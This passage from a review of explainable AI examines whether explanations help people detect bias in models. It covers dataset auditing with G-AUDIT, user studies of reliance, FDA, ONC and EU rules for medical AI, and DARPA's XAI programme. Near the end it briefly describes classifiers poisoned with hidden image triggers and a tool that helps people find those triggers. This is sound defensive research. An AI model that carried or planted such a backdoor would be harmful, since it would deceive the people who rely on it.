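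Researchers trained the networks in these studies to predict race. Their success, like that of a probe, shows that information about race is available, but not that a network trained to diagnose disease uses it. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest X-ray models wrongly classified Black and female patients as healthy more often than White and male patients. Recognising race might explain the racial gap, but the accuracy figures don't prove that it does.

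An auditor can investigate further without knowing where the signal is. Hospitals often record race, so the auditor can compare error rates between groups. With white-box access, the auditor can also remove the direction that encodes race from the activations and check whether the diagnoses change. Both tests depend on somebody having thought of race, and a heatmap spread over the whole chest would be unlikely to suggest it.

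### Finding suspects in the data

If explanations work best when someone already suspects a particular bias, the training data is a sensible place to look for possible biases. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) presents a tool for this called G-AUDIT, developed by researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration. It runs before anyone trains the diagnostic model. For every recorded attribute, such as age, clinic or image size, it calculates two quantities.

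The first is *utility*, which measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

Y is the label, A is the attribute, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If half of all skin photographs show a malignant lesion, H(Y) is 1 bit. If half the photographs come from a clinic with 80% malignant cases and half from a clinic with 20%, knowing the clinic reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the utility of "clinic" is 0.28. If both clinics had 50% malignant cases, the utility would be 0. The published scores also adjust for chance and the number of categories.

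The other quantity is *detectability*. The software trains a network to predict the attribute from the image and measures how much information the predictions give about the true value. A shortcut needs both properties, because a classifier cannot use the clinic as a cue if the clinic leaves no trace in its photographs. When the disease affects the image, the network could guess the clinic by recognising cancer, so the software trains separate predictors on the malignant and the benign cases.

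Drenkow and colleagues applied this to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 training images of skin lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Part of the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Few auditors would have checked image height first. An image's original height probably indicates which camera or clinic it came from, and the network could still detect that height after the software had resized every image to the same dimensions.

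The team estimated how much harm a seemingly negligible utility of 0.05 could do. They added an artificial mark with about the same utility, trained a classifier, and tested it on images where the mark always indicated the wrong answer. The AUC fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly detectable and few real hospitals would reverse the pattern completely.

The zero for skin colour means that skin colour carried almost no information about malignancy in this collection, so using it as a shortcut would have done little to improve a classifier's accuracy. A classifier could still be less accurate on dark skin because it was trained on few examples of it, and detecting this requires an outcome audit.

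The tool also works on text and tables. In 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients, clinical specialty had higher utility than race or sex in two of three tasks. That doesn't rule out racial bias, because specialty can act as a proxy. In these records, the obstetrics patients were all women and about 95% of the paediatrics patients were Black.

In 34,386 intensive care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing measurements, such as an unrecorded temperature. Others were treatments, including ventilators and drugs that raise blood pressure. Ventilator use may be a sound sign that a patient is gravely ill, while a missing temperature may only reflect a ward's routine. The scores do not show whether an attribute is a sound predictor or a shortcut, and Drenkow and colleagues say that telling them apart takes expert knowledge.

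G-AUDIT has a clear advantage over heatmaps because it doesn't require anyone to see the shortcut. Its forerunner for images, *Data AUDIT* (2023), used hundreds of trained models to show that this kind of screening reliably identifies nearly imperceptible artefacts. Race is highly detectable in chest X-rays, so it is a possible shortcut in any collection where the diagnosis is more common in one racial group, even if nobody locates the signal.

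G-AUDIT's main limitation is that it can score only what someone has recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, published in August 2026, gives the example of photographs from a cancer clinic and a general dermatology clinic. The cancer clinic often places a ruler beside a lesion to track its growth, so a classifier can learn to treat rulers as a sign of cancer. If the records list the clinic but not the rulers, G-AUDIT may flag the clinic, but a person still has to look at the photographs to notice the rulers.

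Flagging an attribute also doesn't show that the model relies on it, because the tool examines the data and not the finished model. An auditor who already suspects rulers can use the spurious score to test the classifier directly, by pasting a ruler into benign photographs that don't have one and counting how many diagnoses change to malignant.

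## Whether people notice bias when given explanations

An explanation that contains clear evidence of bias is useful only if the reader draws the right conclusion from it. The 200 people who assessed dog-breed classifiers only had to judge the models. Doctors and loan officers usually see explanations in a decision-support system, software that makes recommendations but leaves the formal decision to a person. Their task is to decide a case, and noticing bias helps the patient or applicant only if it changes the decision.

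### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a model, while reliance is the behaviour of following its advice. Overreliance means following advice that is wrong. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decisions, notes that this is especially a problem when people cannot tell whether the advice is correct. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject a model's advice even when it would improve the decision, often after seeing the model make a mistake. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) describes appropriate reliance as following correct recommendations and overriding incorrect ones.

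Trusting a model more can make people more accurate without making them better at detecting its errors. Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 80.

| Person | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no explanations | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 65 |
| Sees explanations and trusts all advice more | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 77 |
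| Sees explanations and detects errors | 76 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 91 |

The person in the middle row makes 12 more correct decisions than the person who sees no explanations, but catches only one of the model's 20 errors, compared with five. If all 20 errors concern one group of patients, the explanations have made that group worse off.

*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, raises this doubt about several studies in which explanations improved performance. It also finds that explanations can increase people's confidence and their opinion of an AI's usefulness without improving their decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations containing no information about the model produced trust similar to that from real ones. A survey in which doctors say they trust a model more is therefore not evidence that they can tell when it is biased.

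### Hospital clinicians and biased models

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice bias when given explanations in a randomised study published in *JAMA* in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including their symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Two cases came without AI advice to measure baseline accuracy, six came with a model's predictions, and one came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

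Some of the models were reasonably accurate, and the researchers had deliberately biased others. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. While 231 of the clinicians saw only the model's predictions, the other 226, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the parts of the X-ray the model focused on. Malcom and Smith say in the University of Michigan's account of the study, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, that the biased models' heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information such as low bone density.

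Baseline accuracy was 73%. The Hospitalist reports these changes from it, in percentage points:

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models reduced clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, to about 62%. Heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of those points, which was not statistically significant. That recovery is also weak evidence that anyone noticed the bias, because heatmaps added 1.5 points even when the model was sound. Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that the biased models mainly led clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients didn't have.

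Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen explanations they considered obvious and had expected clinicians to notice the problem. To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to know what the highlighting means, recognise that the area is irrelevant, and discount the prediction. The accuracy figures don't show which step failed. The study was a web survey of clinicians who were younger than average, and imaging specialists might have read the heatmaps better. But the planted bias was cruder than most real ones, which should have made it easier to catch.

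### Readable models and large errors

Heatmaps are hard to interpret, so a model with a visible formula might be a better aid. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of showing the formula in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people could see the model's formula. In the first three experiments, the model used either two inputs or eight.

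The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers therefore included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced.

In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it. They also reported more confidence in those predictions than people who saw an eight-input black box, but they followed them no more closely on ordinary apartments. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula corrected the model's predicted price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

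The researchers' explanation is that the formula overloaded people with information, so they overlooked how odd the apartment was. The fourth experiment supports this. Without a warning, people who saw the formula once again corrected the price less than those who didn't, but the difference essentially disappeared when a message in red pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. It also disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price themselves before seeing the model. That experiment differed from the others in several ways, so it is weaker evidence that estimating first helps.

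The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and the errors had nothing to do with race or sex. Still, a generally good formula may also go badly wrong for a patient from a group that is rare in the training data, as it did for the unusual apartment. The experiments do not undermine Rudin's argument that readable models are easier to audit, because studying a formula for weaknesses in advance is a different task from noticing one while deciding a case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which apartments the model would misprice because they had read its formula.

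### Judging whether a prediction is fair

Sometimes an explanation states the bias outright. Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, asked 160 online workers to rate the fairness of predictions about reoffending, using the Broward County data. Some workers saw a model trained on the raw data, and others saw one trained on data that the researchers had adjusted to reduce racial bias. Each worker received one of four kinds of explanation:

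- the weight the model gave to each input;
- how often people in each category, such as an age band, had reoffended;
- the changes that would have flipped the prediction;
- what had happened to people with the same or similar records.

For some defendants, changing race alone flipped the prediction. Workers rated these predictions as less fair, especially with the two kinds of explanation that concern a single case. The counterfactual explanation, which told workers that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been White, was the most effective. But it lowered ratings only among people who already thought using race was unfair. About a third of the workers thought using race was acceptable or were neutral, and they did not rate the raw-data model as less fair than the adjusted one.

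The explanation showed these people the relevant fact, but they did not consider it a problem. An organisation that relies on its staff to object to bias therefore also depends on what they consider unfair. However, Dodge and colleagues measured opinions, and people who call a model unfair may still follow it.

### Deciding with biased advice

Schoeffer and colleagues measured participants' decisions about whether the person described in a short biography was a professor or a teacher. Two models gave identical recommendations, with errors that followed gender stereotypes, such as labelling female professors as teachers. The explanations for one model highlighted gendered words, and those for the other highlighted words relevant to the job. A third group saw no explanations.

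Participants were equally accurate in all three groups. Those who saw gendered words overrode recommendations that matched the stereotype more often, which narrowed the gap in error rates between men and women. Those who saw job-related words relied on the model in a way that widened the gap. In *When Should Humans Override AI?*, an article from the University of Texas, Gallaga reports that overrides were 4.5 percentage points more likely with gendered words than with job-related ones, but no more accurate.

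The gap can narrow even if readers can't tell which labels are wrong. Suppose a model labels 40 women as teachers, and 20 of them are really professors. A reader who suspects bias and randomly relabels ten of the 40 as professors will, on average, correct five errors and create five new ones. Accuracy stays the same, but the number of female professors mistaken for teachers falls from 20 to 15.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) studied bias through proxies as well as protected attributes. They asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model that gave favourable predictions for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. For some participants the model used gender directly, and for others it used the applicant's university and penalised women's colleges. Some participants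 also saw a chart of how much each input had contributed to the prediction.

The charts helped people recognise the bias when gender was listed, but not when the model used the applicant's university instead. In both cases, people who saw a chart accepted fewer women than people who saw none, while their acceptance of men hardly changed. Some adopted the model's bias as their own opinion, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

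The researchers then told everyone that the model had failed the 80% rule, and told some of those in the university condition which colleges mostly women attended. People in the university condition who saw charts then made more equal decisions. But their decisions were no fairer than those made with neither charts nor disclosures, so the disclosures seem mainly to have undone the harm from the charts. A few people were still unmoved, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

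Showing people that a model used gender made decisions more equal in one study and less equal in the other. This may be because the loan charts listed gender beside several ordinary inputs, which gave people other reasons to agree with the model. The studies also used different measures, error rates in one and acceptance rates in the other. Whatever the reason, a designer could not count on such an explanation to make decisions fairer.

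Researchers have more recently tried showing people the model's overall bias. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with simulated AI advice, and with advice plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The average gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for White candidates was 26.6 points when they decided alone, 16.7 with advice, and 11.1 with advice and the chart.

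However, participants made eight decisions alone, 16 with advice and 32 with the charts, and small samples produce larger gaps by chance. Participants were right 60% of the time, and someone with that accuracy who ignored race would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study found no significant problem with the unequal numbers, but chance could account for most or all of the apparent improvement. The charts did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (59% of the time without them and 57% with them).

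### The white box paradox

Explanations can also make overreliance worse. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) describes the "white box paradox", in which persuasive explanations lead people to trust advice even when it is wrong, so greater transparency either does not help or does harm.

Researchers showed ten Italian clinicians predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, each with three kinds of explanation. Every clinician saw five correct and five incorrect predictions, and on average they agreed with 86%. Even if they accepted all 50 correct predictions, they accepted at least 36 of the 50 incorrect ones. More experienced clinicians tended to agree more often. The most popular explanations were SHAP charts, and the two clinicians whom the researchers timed spent only 17 seconds on each.

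This study cannot show that the explanations caused the agreement, because every clinician saw them, though people often have this kind of evidence in mind when they warn about explanations. The study also counted a prediction as "incorrect" if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and many of those cases seem to have been borderline.

The randomised experiments are better evidence. Charts led Goyal's participants to accept fewer women, and seeing a model's formula made people less likely to correct it when it overpriced apartments. But heatmaps did not make Jabbour's clinicians any worse at handling biased models. Explanations can therefore make people worse at catching a model's bias or errors, but they don't always.

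### Where explanations helped

Some studies find that people make better decisions with explanations, mostly when the model's advice is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the gain from the heatmaps was not statistically significant.

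*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested 121 people. They identified 10% of the patients who had strep throat when using a standard clinical rule, and about 60% with AI advice. The improvement was about as large when they saw the model's performance figures as when they saw an explanation of its prediction. The advice itself probably caused most of the effect in both studies, and neither result suggests that readers would notice a biased model.

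Explanations exposed problems better when people also knew what to look for. Workers in Dodge's study responded to the counterfactual about race if they already objected to using race. Participants in Goyal's study recognised a bias against women's colleges after learning which colleges those were. The message about unusual rooms also told people what to look for, although it concerned the apartment and not the model. Someone who sees "university: −8" on a chart cannot check whether the university is a proxy for sex without knowing who attends it.

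Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning people about unusual cases, asking them to make their own estimate first, and showing the model's workings only on request. Jabbour recommends testing models for bias before hospitals use them. Such testing would not depend on a busy clinician noticing a misplaced heatmap.

Most of these experiments used charts, heatmaps or highlighted words, but language models can explain a diagnosis in fluent prose. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that studies of doctors using such models have mostly measured whether the model's diagnosis was correct and neglected how its explanation influenced the doctor.

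## Use in healthcare

Explanation methods are common in research on medical AI but much rarer in the products that hospitals buy. Research teams made the altered skin photographs and chest X-rays, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study saw heatmaps in a web survey, not in their hospitals' software. There is far more public evidence about products showing explanations to doctors than about manufacturers using explanations privately to look for bias.

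### What authorised products show

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell and keeps a public list of those that use AI. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) reports that the list has 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 last year. Most of the devices analyse images. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports a count of 1,430 devices authorised by the end of 2025, of which 1,094 went through the FDA's radiology panel.

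The FDA's list of authorised AI devices is a rough guide to what hospitals use. According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA calls the list incomplete because it includes only devices whose public summaries contain AI-related terms. Hospitals may never buy some of the listed devices, and they use many risk scores built into their record software that the FDA never reviewed.

The most detailed figures on explanations are older and cover only part of the list. Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA issued 140 clearances for 104 products that use deep learning to help doctors interpret medical images. Some products add supporting information to the basic prediction:

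| Supporting information | Example | Products |
|---|---|---|
| None | The scan is "suspicious" | The most common case |
| Location | A box or heatmap over a suspected bleed | The next most common |
| Description in words | The lesion is "round" | 5 |
| Measurement | The lesion is 2 cm across | 5 |
| Similar cases | A training image with the same finding | 1 |
| Counterfactual image | The scan altered until the prediction changes | 0 |

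Even products that mark locations explain little. When a product is designed to find lesions, the box around a lesion is its output and does not show how the product identified it.

The lack of explanations is partly due to how the FDA classifies products. Triage tools made up 59% of the 104 products, including all 14 for bleeding inside the skull. They move suspicious scans up a doctor's queue but do not mark findings on the image. The doctor still reads every scan and can reach the right diagnosis without knowing why the software flagged it. But if a triage tool misses more bleeds in one group of patients, those patients wait longer, and the doctor is unlikely to notice the pattern.

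The picture may have changed since 2023, but newer counts mostly cover other things, such as medical specialty and legal pathway. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, by Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, reviewed the public summaries of 1,016 devices. Only 55.8% named machine learning, deep learning or convolutional networks, and 15.6% gave no detail about AI. For many devices, it is therefore impossible to tell from the public record whether the model is a neural network.

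### A sepsis alert that lists contributing factors

A risk score based on a patient's record is easier to annotate than an image because its inputs are named variables. COMPOSER, a deep network that UC San Diego Health introduced in two emergency departments in December 2022, produces such a score. It estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from information such as vital signs, laboratory results and medical history. If a patient's data differ too much from the training data, it makes no prediction.

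When the risk score is high enough, a nurse receives an alert listing the inputs that contributed most to it. This list can be useful even to someone who knows nothing about neural networks. If it includes a very low blood pressure and the nurse knows that the cuff had slipped, the nurse can measure the pressure again.

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues evaluated the system in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care and survival* (2024), using data on 6,217 patients with sepsis from before and after its introduction. They estimated that it reduced deaths in hospital by 1.9 percentage points. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. They also tested the alert as a whole, so the result does not show whether the list of factors made a difference.

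Explanations that appear only with alerts can fail to reveal bias in a sepsis model. If the model underestimates the risk for one group, it will raise too few alerts for that group, and nurses will see no explanations for the patients it misses. To find those patients, the hospital has to look up who later developed sepsis and compare the groups.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues found serious problems with the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used product from a leading US supplier of hospital record software. They tested the model's overall accuracy, not bias, on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that the company had reported. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients.

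The health news outlet STAT reported that one of the model's inputs was whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so they may learn little from an alert based partly on that order. Reading the list of inputs would have been enough to spot this problem, but not to find out how many patients the model missed.

### Checks for bias before and after release

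Nobody outside the companies knows how often developers use explanations to look for bias before releasing a product. The public summaries contain little information about testing of any kind. Loganathan and colleagues found references to prospective validation, in which researchers plan a test before collecting new data for it, for fewer than one in five of the devices they reviewed.

Almost all AI medical devices in the US (1,376 of 1,430, according to AuntMinnie) reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The older device need not use AI, and the company does not have to show that patients do better with the new one.

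*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) searched a trial registry and the medical literature for evidence on every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Only 34 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial. Three had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Most of the studies were observational, with small and fairly uniform groups of patients and few analyses by subgroup.

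Excluding people from trials matters most for bias, because a trial cannot show how well a device works for people it left out. Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez, one of the researchers, told the radiology news site AuntMinnie that trials almost always excluded children and often excluded people who didn't speak English. According to AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, a third of radiology trials and 42% of cardiovascular ones excluded pregnant patients. The radiology figure may represent a single trial, since only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial.

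The search covered public evidence, so it may have missed tests that companies did not publish. Manufacturers also send the FDA reports that doctors cannot see. The team accepts that the gap does not prove the FDA is inattentive, but proposes testing every device on diverse past data before clearance and requiring that patients' demographics be reported. A prospective study of at least 500 patients would follow around the time of clearance, and then trials of at least 2,000 patients would run at several hospitals, with subgroup analyses chosen in advance. About three-quarters of current trials have fewer than 500 patients.

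Outside researchers have done most of the published work on bias in medical products. Obermeyer's team found the care-management algorithm's bias by comparing outcomes. Explanations have rarely raised a suspicion of racial bias in products already on sale, but they did when dermatologists examined altered photographs for the five classifiers, two of which were smartphone apps. Tools such as G-AUDIT can search training data for possible shortcuts before a model exists, but a hospital buying a finished product rarely has that data.

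Hospitals and insurers can also learn from recording what happens to a model's recommendations. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, is testing AI-assisted approval of treatments in six states. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that 84% had approval after clinicians reviewed the rest, so clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The software may have been right to pass some of these to a person, so the figure is not a pure error rate. Breaking it down by patient group would be a simple outcome audit.

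### The "false hope" dispute

The best-known critique of explainable AI for doctors is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam. They argue that doctors cannot use current explanation methods to judge whether to trust a model's decision about an individual patient. When a heatmap highlights part of a lung, doctors tend to assume that the model used the same feature there that they would have used, so a bad model can look reasonable.

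"The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care" (Ghassemi et al., 2021) recommends that hospitals rely on thorough validation rather than explanations. This means testing a model on patients from the developer's own data and from elsewhere. The paper still supports using explanations to help developers find faults and audit their models.

*Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) warns mainly that post hoc explanations may not reflect how a model reached its output. A doctor who relies on such an explanation can feel better informed without being so, and the explanation does little to establish who is accountable for a mistake. The paper recommends that regulators focus on safety and effectiveness, with clinical trials for more AI products, instead of requiring explanations.

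Medicine already accepts some treatments on good evidence that they work, without a full explanation of how. Doctors prescribed paracetamol for decades while they only partly understood how it relieves pain. IDx-DR, an AI product now called LumineticsCore, has met a comparable standard. It checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and can give a result without a doctor interpreting the image. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested it in a prospective trial with 900 patients at primary care clinics. It correctly identified 87% of those with more than mild disease and 91% of those without. A clinic deciding whether to use the system would find these figures more useful than a heatmap.

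The comparison with drugs is limited because a model's accuracy, unlike the chemical in a tablet, may change from one hospital to another, depending on the scanner or on how staff record data. The COVID-19 networks, for example, did much worse on X-rays from Spain. This variation is a good reason to repeat the validation at each hospital, but it supports explanations only to the extent that they help engineers find out what went wrong.

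Supporters of explanation reply that validation is about groups, while a doctor is responsible for one patient. A doctor who knows that a model is right 90% of the time still doesn't know whether this patient is among the other 10%. Rudin's point about judges also applies to doctors, who can't combine a score with what they know about a patient unless they can see what the score already includes. The nurse with the faulty blood pressure reading is a medical example of this, and a list of inputs does help in that case.

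Advocates of explainable AI also argue that patients are owed an explanation. A doctor who recommends surgery is expected to say why, partly so that the patient can refuse or seek a second opinion. It seems wrong for that duty to disappear because the recommendation came from software. A patient who is turned down for a programme can't learn the reason from the model's AUC, which measures its overall performance.

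Helping patients object to a model's result is a convincing reason to give them explanations, but only true ones. A patient who hears a plausible reason that the model did not use is less able to object than one who hears that the reason is unknown. Even without a general way to explain deep networks, hospitals can honestly say which information the model used, whether a specific change to that information would have altered the result, and how well the model works for similar patients. They can say considerably more where a readable model performs as well as a deep network.

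Supporters of explanations can also fairly point out that validation is often missing. Three of 1,357 devices were tested on patient outcomes, so a doctor who gives up explanations in favour of validation may end up with neither. But a heatmap does not replace the missing trial, and Jabbour's experiment suggests that it would not protect patients from a biased model.

For detecting bias, the argument for validation is stronger than the one for explanation, provided that the tests compare groups of patients. A model that fails badly for 5% of patients can still have excellent overall accuracy. Buyers often get only a single average accuracy figure, which neither *The false hope* nor its critics would accept as sufficient.

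### What the rules require

US law gives software developers an incentive to explain individual recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software for clinicians does not count as a medical device, so the FDA does not review it. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they need not rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify for this exemption.

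The condition makes an explanation a substitute for outside testing. In experiments, clinicians have often failed to catch bad advice even when they could see the basis for it, which weakens the case for this substitution.

For software that does count as a device, the FDA puts more emphasis on testing. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on AI devices, covering applications for authorisation and monitoring after release. The draft recommends that companies report performance separately by characteristics such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. It does not generally require an explanation of each result. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported in October that finalising the guidance was among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. Even the final version would not be binding.

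In 2024, the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published guiding principles on transparency, encouraging makers to communicate a model's limitations, known biases and, where available, its logic. Rules for products based on generative AI are at an earlier stage. The FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper in August to seek comments on how to assess these products' risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

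Hospital record software is subject to separate US requirements. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes". These include who developed and funded the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, and how well it performed in validation. They also include how the developer tried to make the tool fair and any measurements of its fairness.

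The source attributes describe the tool as a whole and don't explain individual scores. For simpler tools based on published guidelines, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) lists attributes such as a research citation and the developer's name.

Most of these requirements will soon end for predictive tools. In December 2025, ONC proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revising seven more. One of the revisions would "fully remove" the "model card" requirements. The law firm Reed Smith noted that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14 criteria, but it still ends the model card requirements, along with the requirement that developers apply risk management to their predictive tools. *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the effective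 date as 28 December 2026, so the old requirements apply until then.

ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that compliance was expensive, and that the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination already address algorithm safety. Nonalgorithmic accepts the point about clinicians but reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital staff who choose tools and monitor their safety.

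This objection seems right. A busy nurse has little use for a table of validation results, but a purchasing committee could ask why a tool had never been tested on patients like the hospital's own. Hospitals can still demand the same information in their contracts, though a large hospital system will probably get it more easily than a small rural one.

The federal rule against discrimination is narrower than ONC's argument suggests. Since May 2025, it has required health care organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The care-management algorithm, for instance, did not use race as an input, so a search for race would have missed it. The rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply to such a tool, but someone would first have to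 discover the unequal results.

The European Union's AI Act classifies most AI medical devices that need outside assessment as "high-risk". Their makers will have to examine training data for biases that could harm people or lead to discrimination. They will also have to design each system so that users can interpret its output, and supply instructions that cover, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The Act does not prescribe a method for making output interpretable, so a maker could try anything from a heatmap to a clear description of what a score means.

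These duties do not yet apply to makers of medical devices. The Act originally set a start date of August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving it to August 2028.

The Act also gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the part that a high-risk AI system played in some decisions about them. The right applies to systems on a separate list of sensitive uses, which includes emergency triage of patients and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for health care. It does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. If a network misread a patient's scan, the patient would therefore usually have no right under the Act to an explanation, but someone whom a triage system gave low priority could have one.

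## Use in the military

The US military paid for much of the early research on explainable AI, and armed forces now use AI to recommend targets on a large scale. It is hard to tell how far the research has influenced the systems in use, because governments usually classify the details. Most public knowledge of these systems comes from journalists, officials' statements and a few experiments.

### DARPA's explainable AI programme

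The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran its Explainable AI (XAI) programme from 2017 to 2021. According to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the programme aimed to produce models that were easier to explain but still accurate, and to help people understand such models, trust them to the right degree and manage them effectively.

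The research teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analytics, a model picks out events of interest from multimedia data, and an intelligence analyst has to decide whether to act on its recommendation. In autonomy, a model controls a machine on simulated missions, and an operator needs to know why it acts as it does. Gunning and Aha list three requirements in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*: more explainable models, good ways of presenting the explanations, and an understanding of the psychology of explanation. The teams tried readable models, networks altered to learn features that people can understand, and simpler models fitted to a black box, as in LIME.

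They also tested their explanations on people. Turek, in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 2021 presentation by the programme's manager, counts 12,700 participants, about 10,800 of whom worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on a crowdsourcing website. Turek's main conclusions are that:

- people prefer AI systems that explain their decisions;
- explanations improve performance only if the task is hard enough for people to need them;
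- explanations help more when the AI is wrong, and are particularly valuable in unusual cases;
- the effort of interpreting an explanation can make people perform worse;
- letting people give the system advice increases their trust well beyond what explanations achieve alone.

The claim that explanations help more when the AI is wrong is the most important one for detecting bias, but it fits poorly with some of the experiments described earlier. Heatmaps barely helped clinicians who had advice from a biased model, and a visible formula made people worse at correcting the price of an unusual apartment. Turek does not give the figures behind the conclusion, so it is difficult to say why the results differ. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by programme participants, reports that the user studies posed many challenges, including choosing reasonable quantitative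 measures. None of Turek's conclusions concerns unequal treatment of different groups.

One project addressed a problem similar to hidden bias. An attacker can "poison" a classifier by training it to give a wrong answer whenever a hidden trigger, such as a patch of colour, appears in the image. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built a tool that generates altered images to estimate the trigger, and the user then tests these candidates on the classifier. As of September 2020, a person using the tool detected poisoned classifiers better than automated systems did alone. This is encouraging, but the person's only task was to find a fault, which is rarely true of a soldier using a finished system.

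DARPA planned to end the programme with a software toolkit that others could refine and move into defence or commercial products. DOT&E's *XAI* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's test office, still described the goal as giving future developers a range of design options. Neither these pages nor Turek's presentation names a weapon or targeting system in service that uses the programme's methods. Such systems may exist, since a contractor could use the tools privately or in classified work, but these sources do not show what the programme changed in the field.

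### What bias means in targeting

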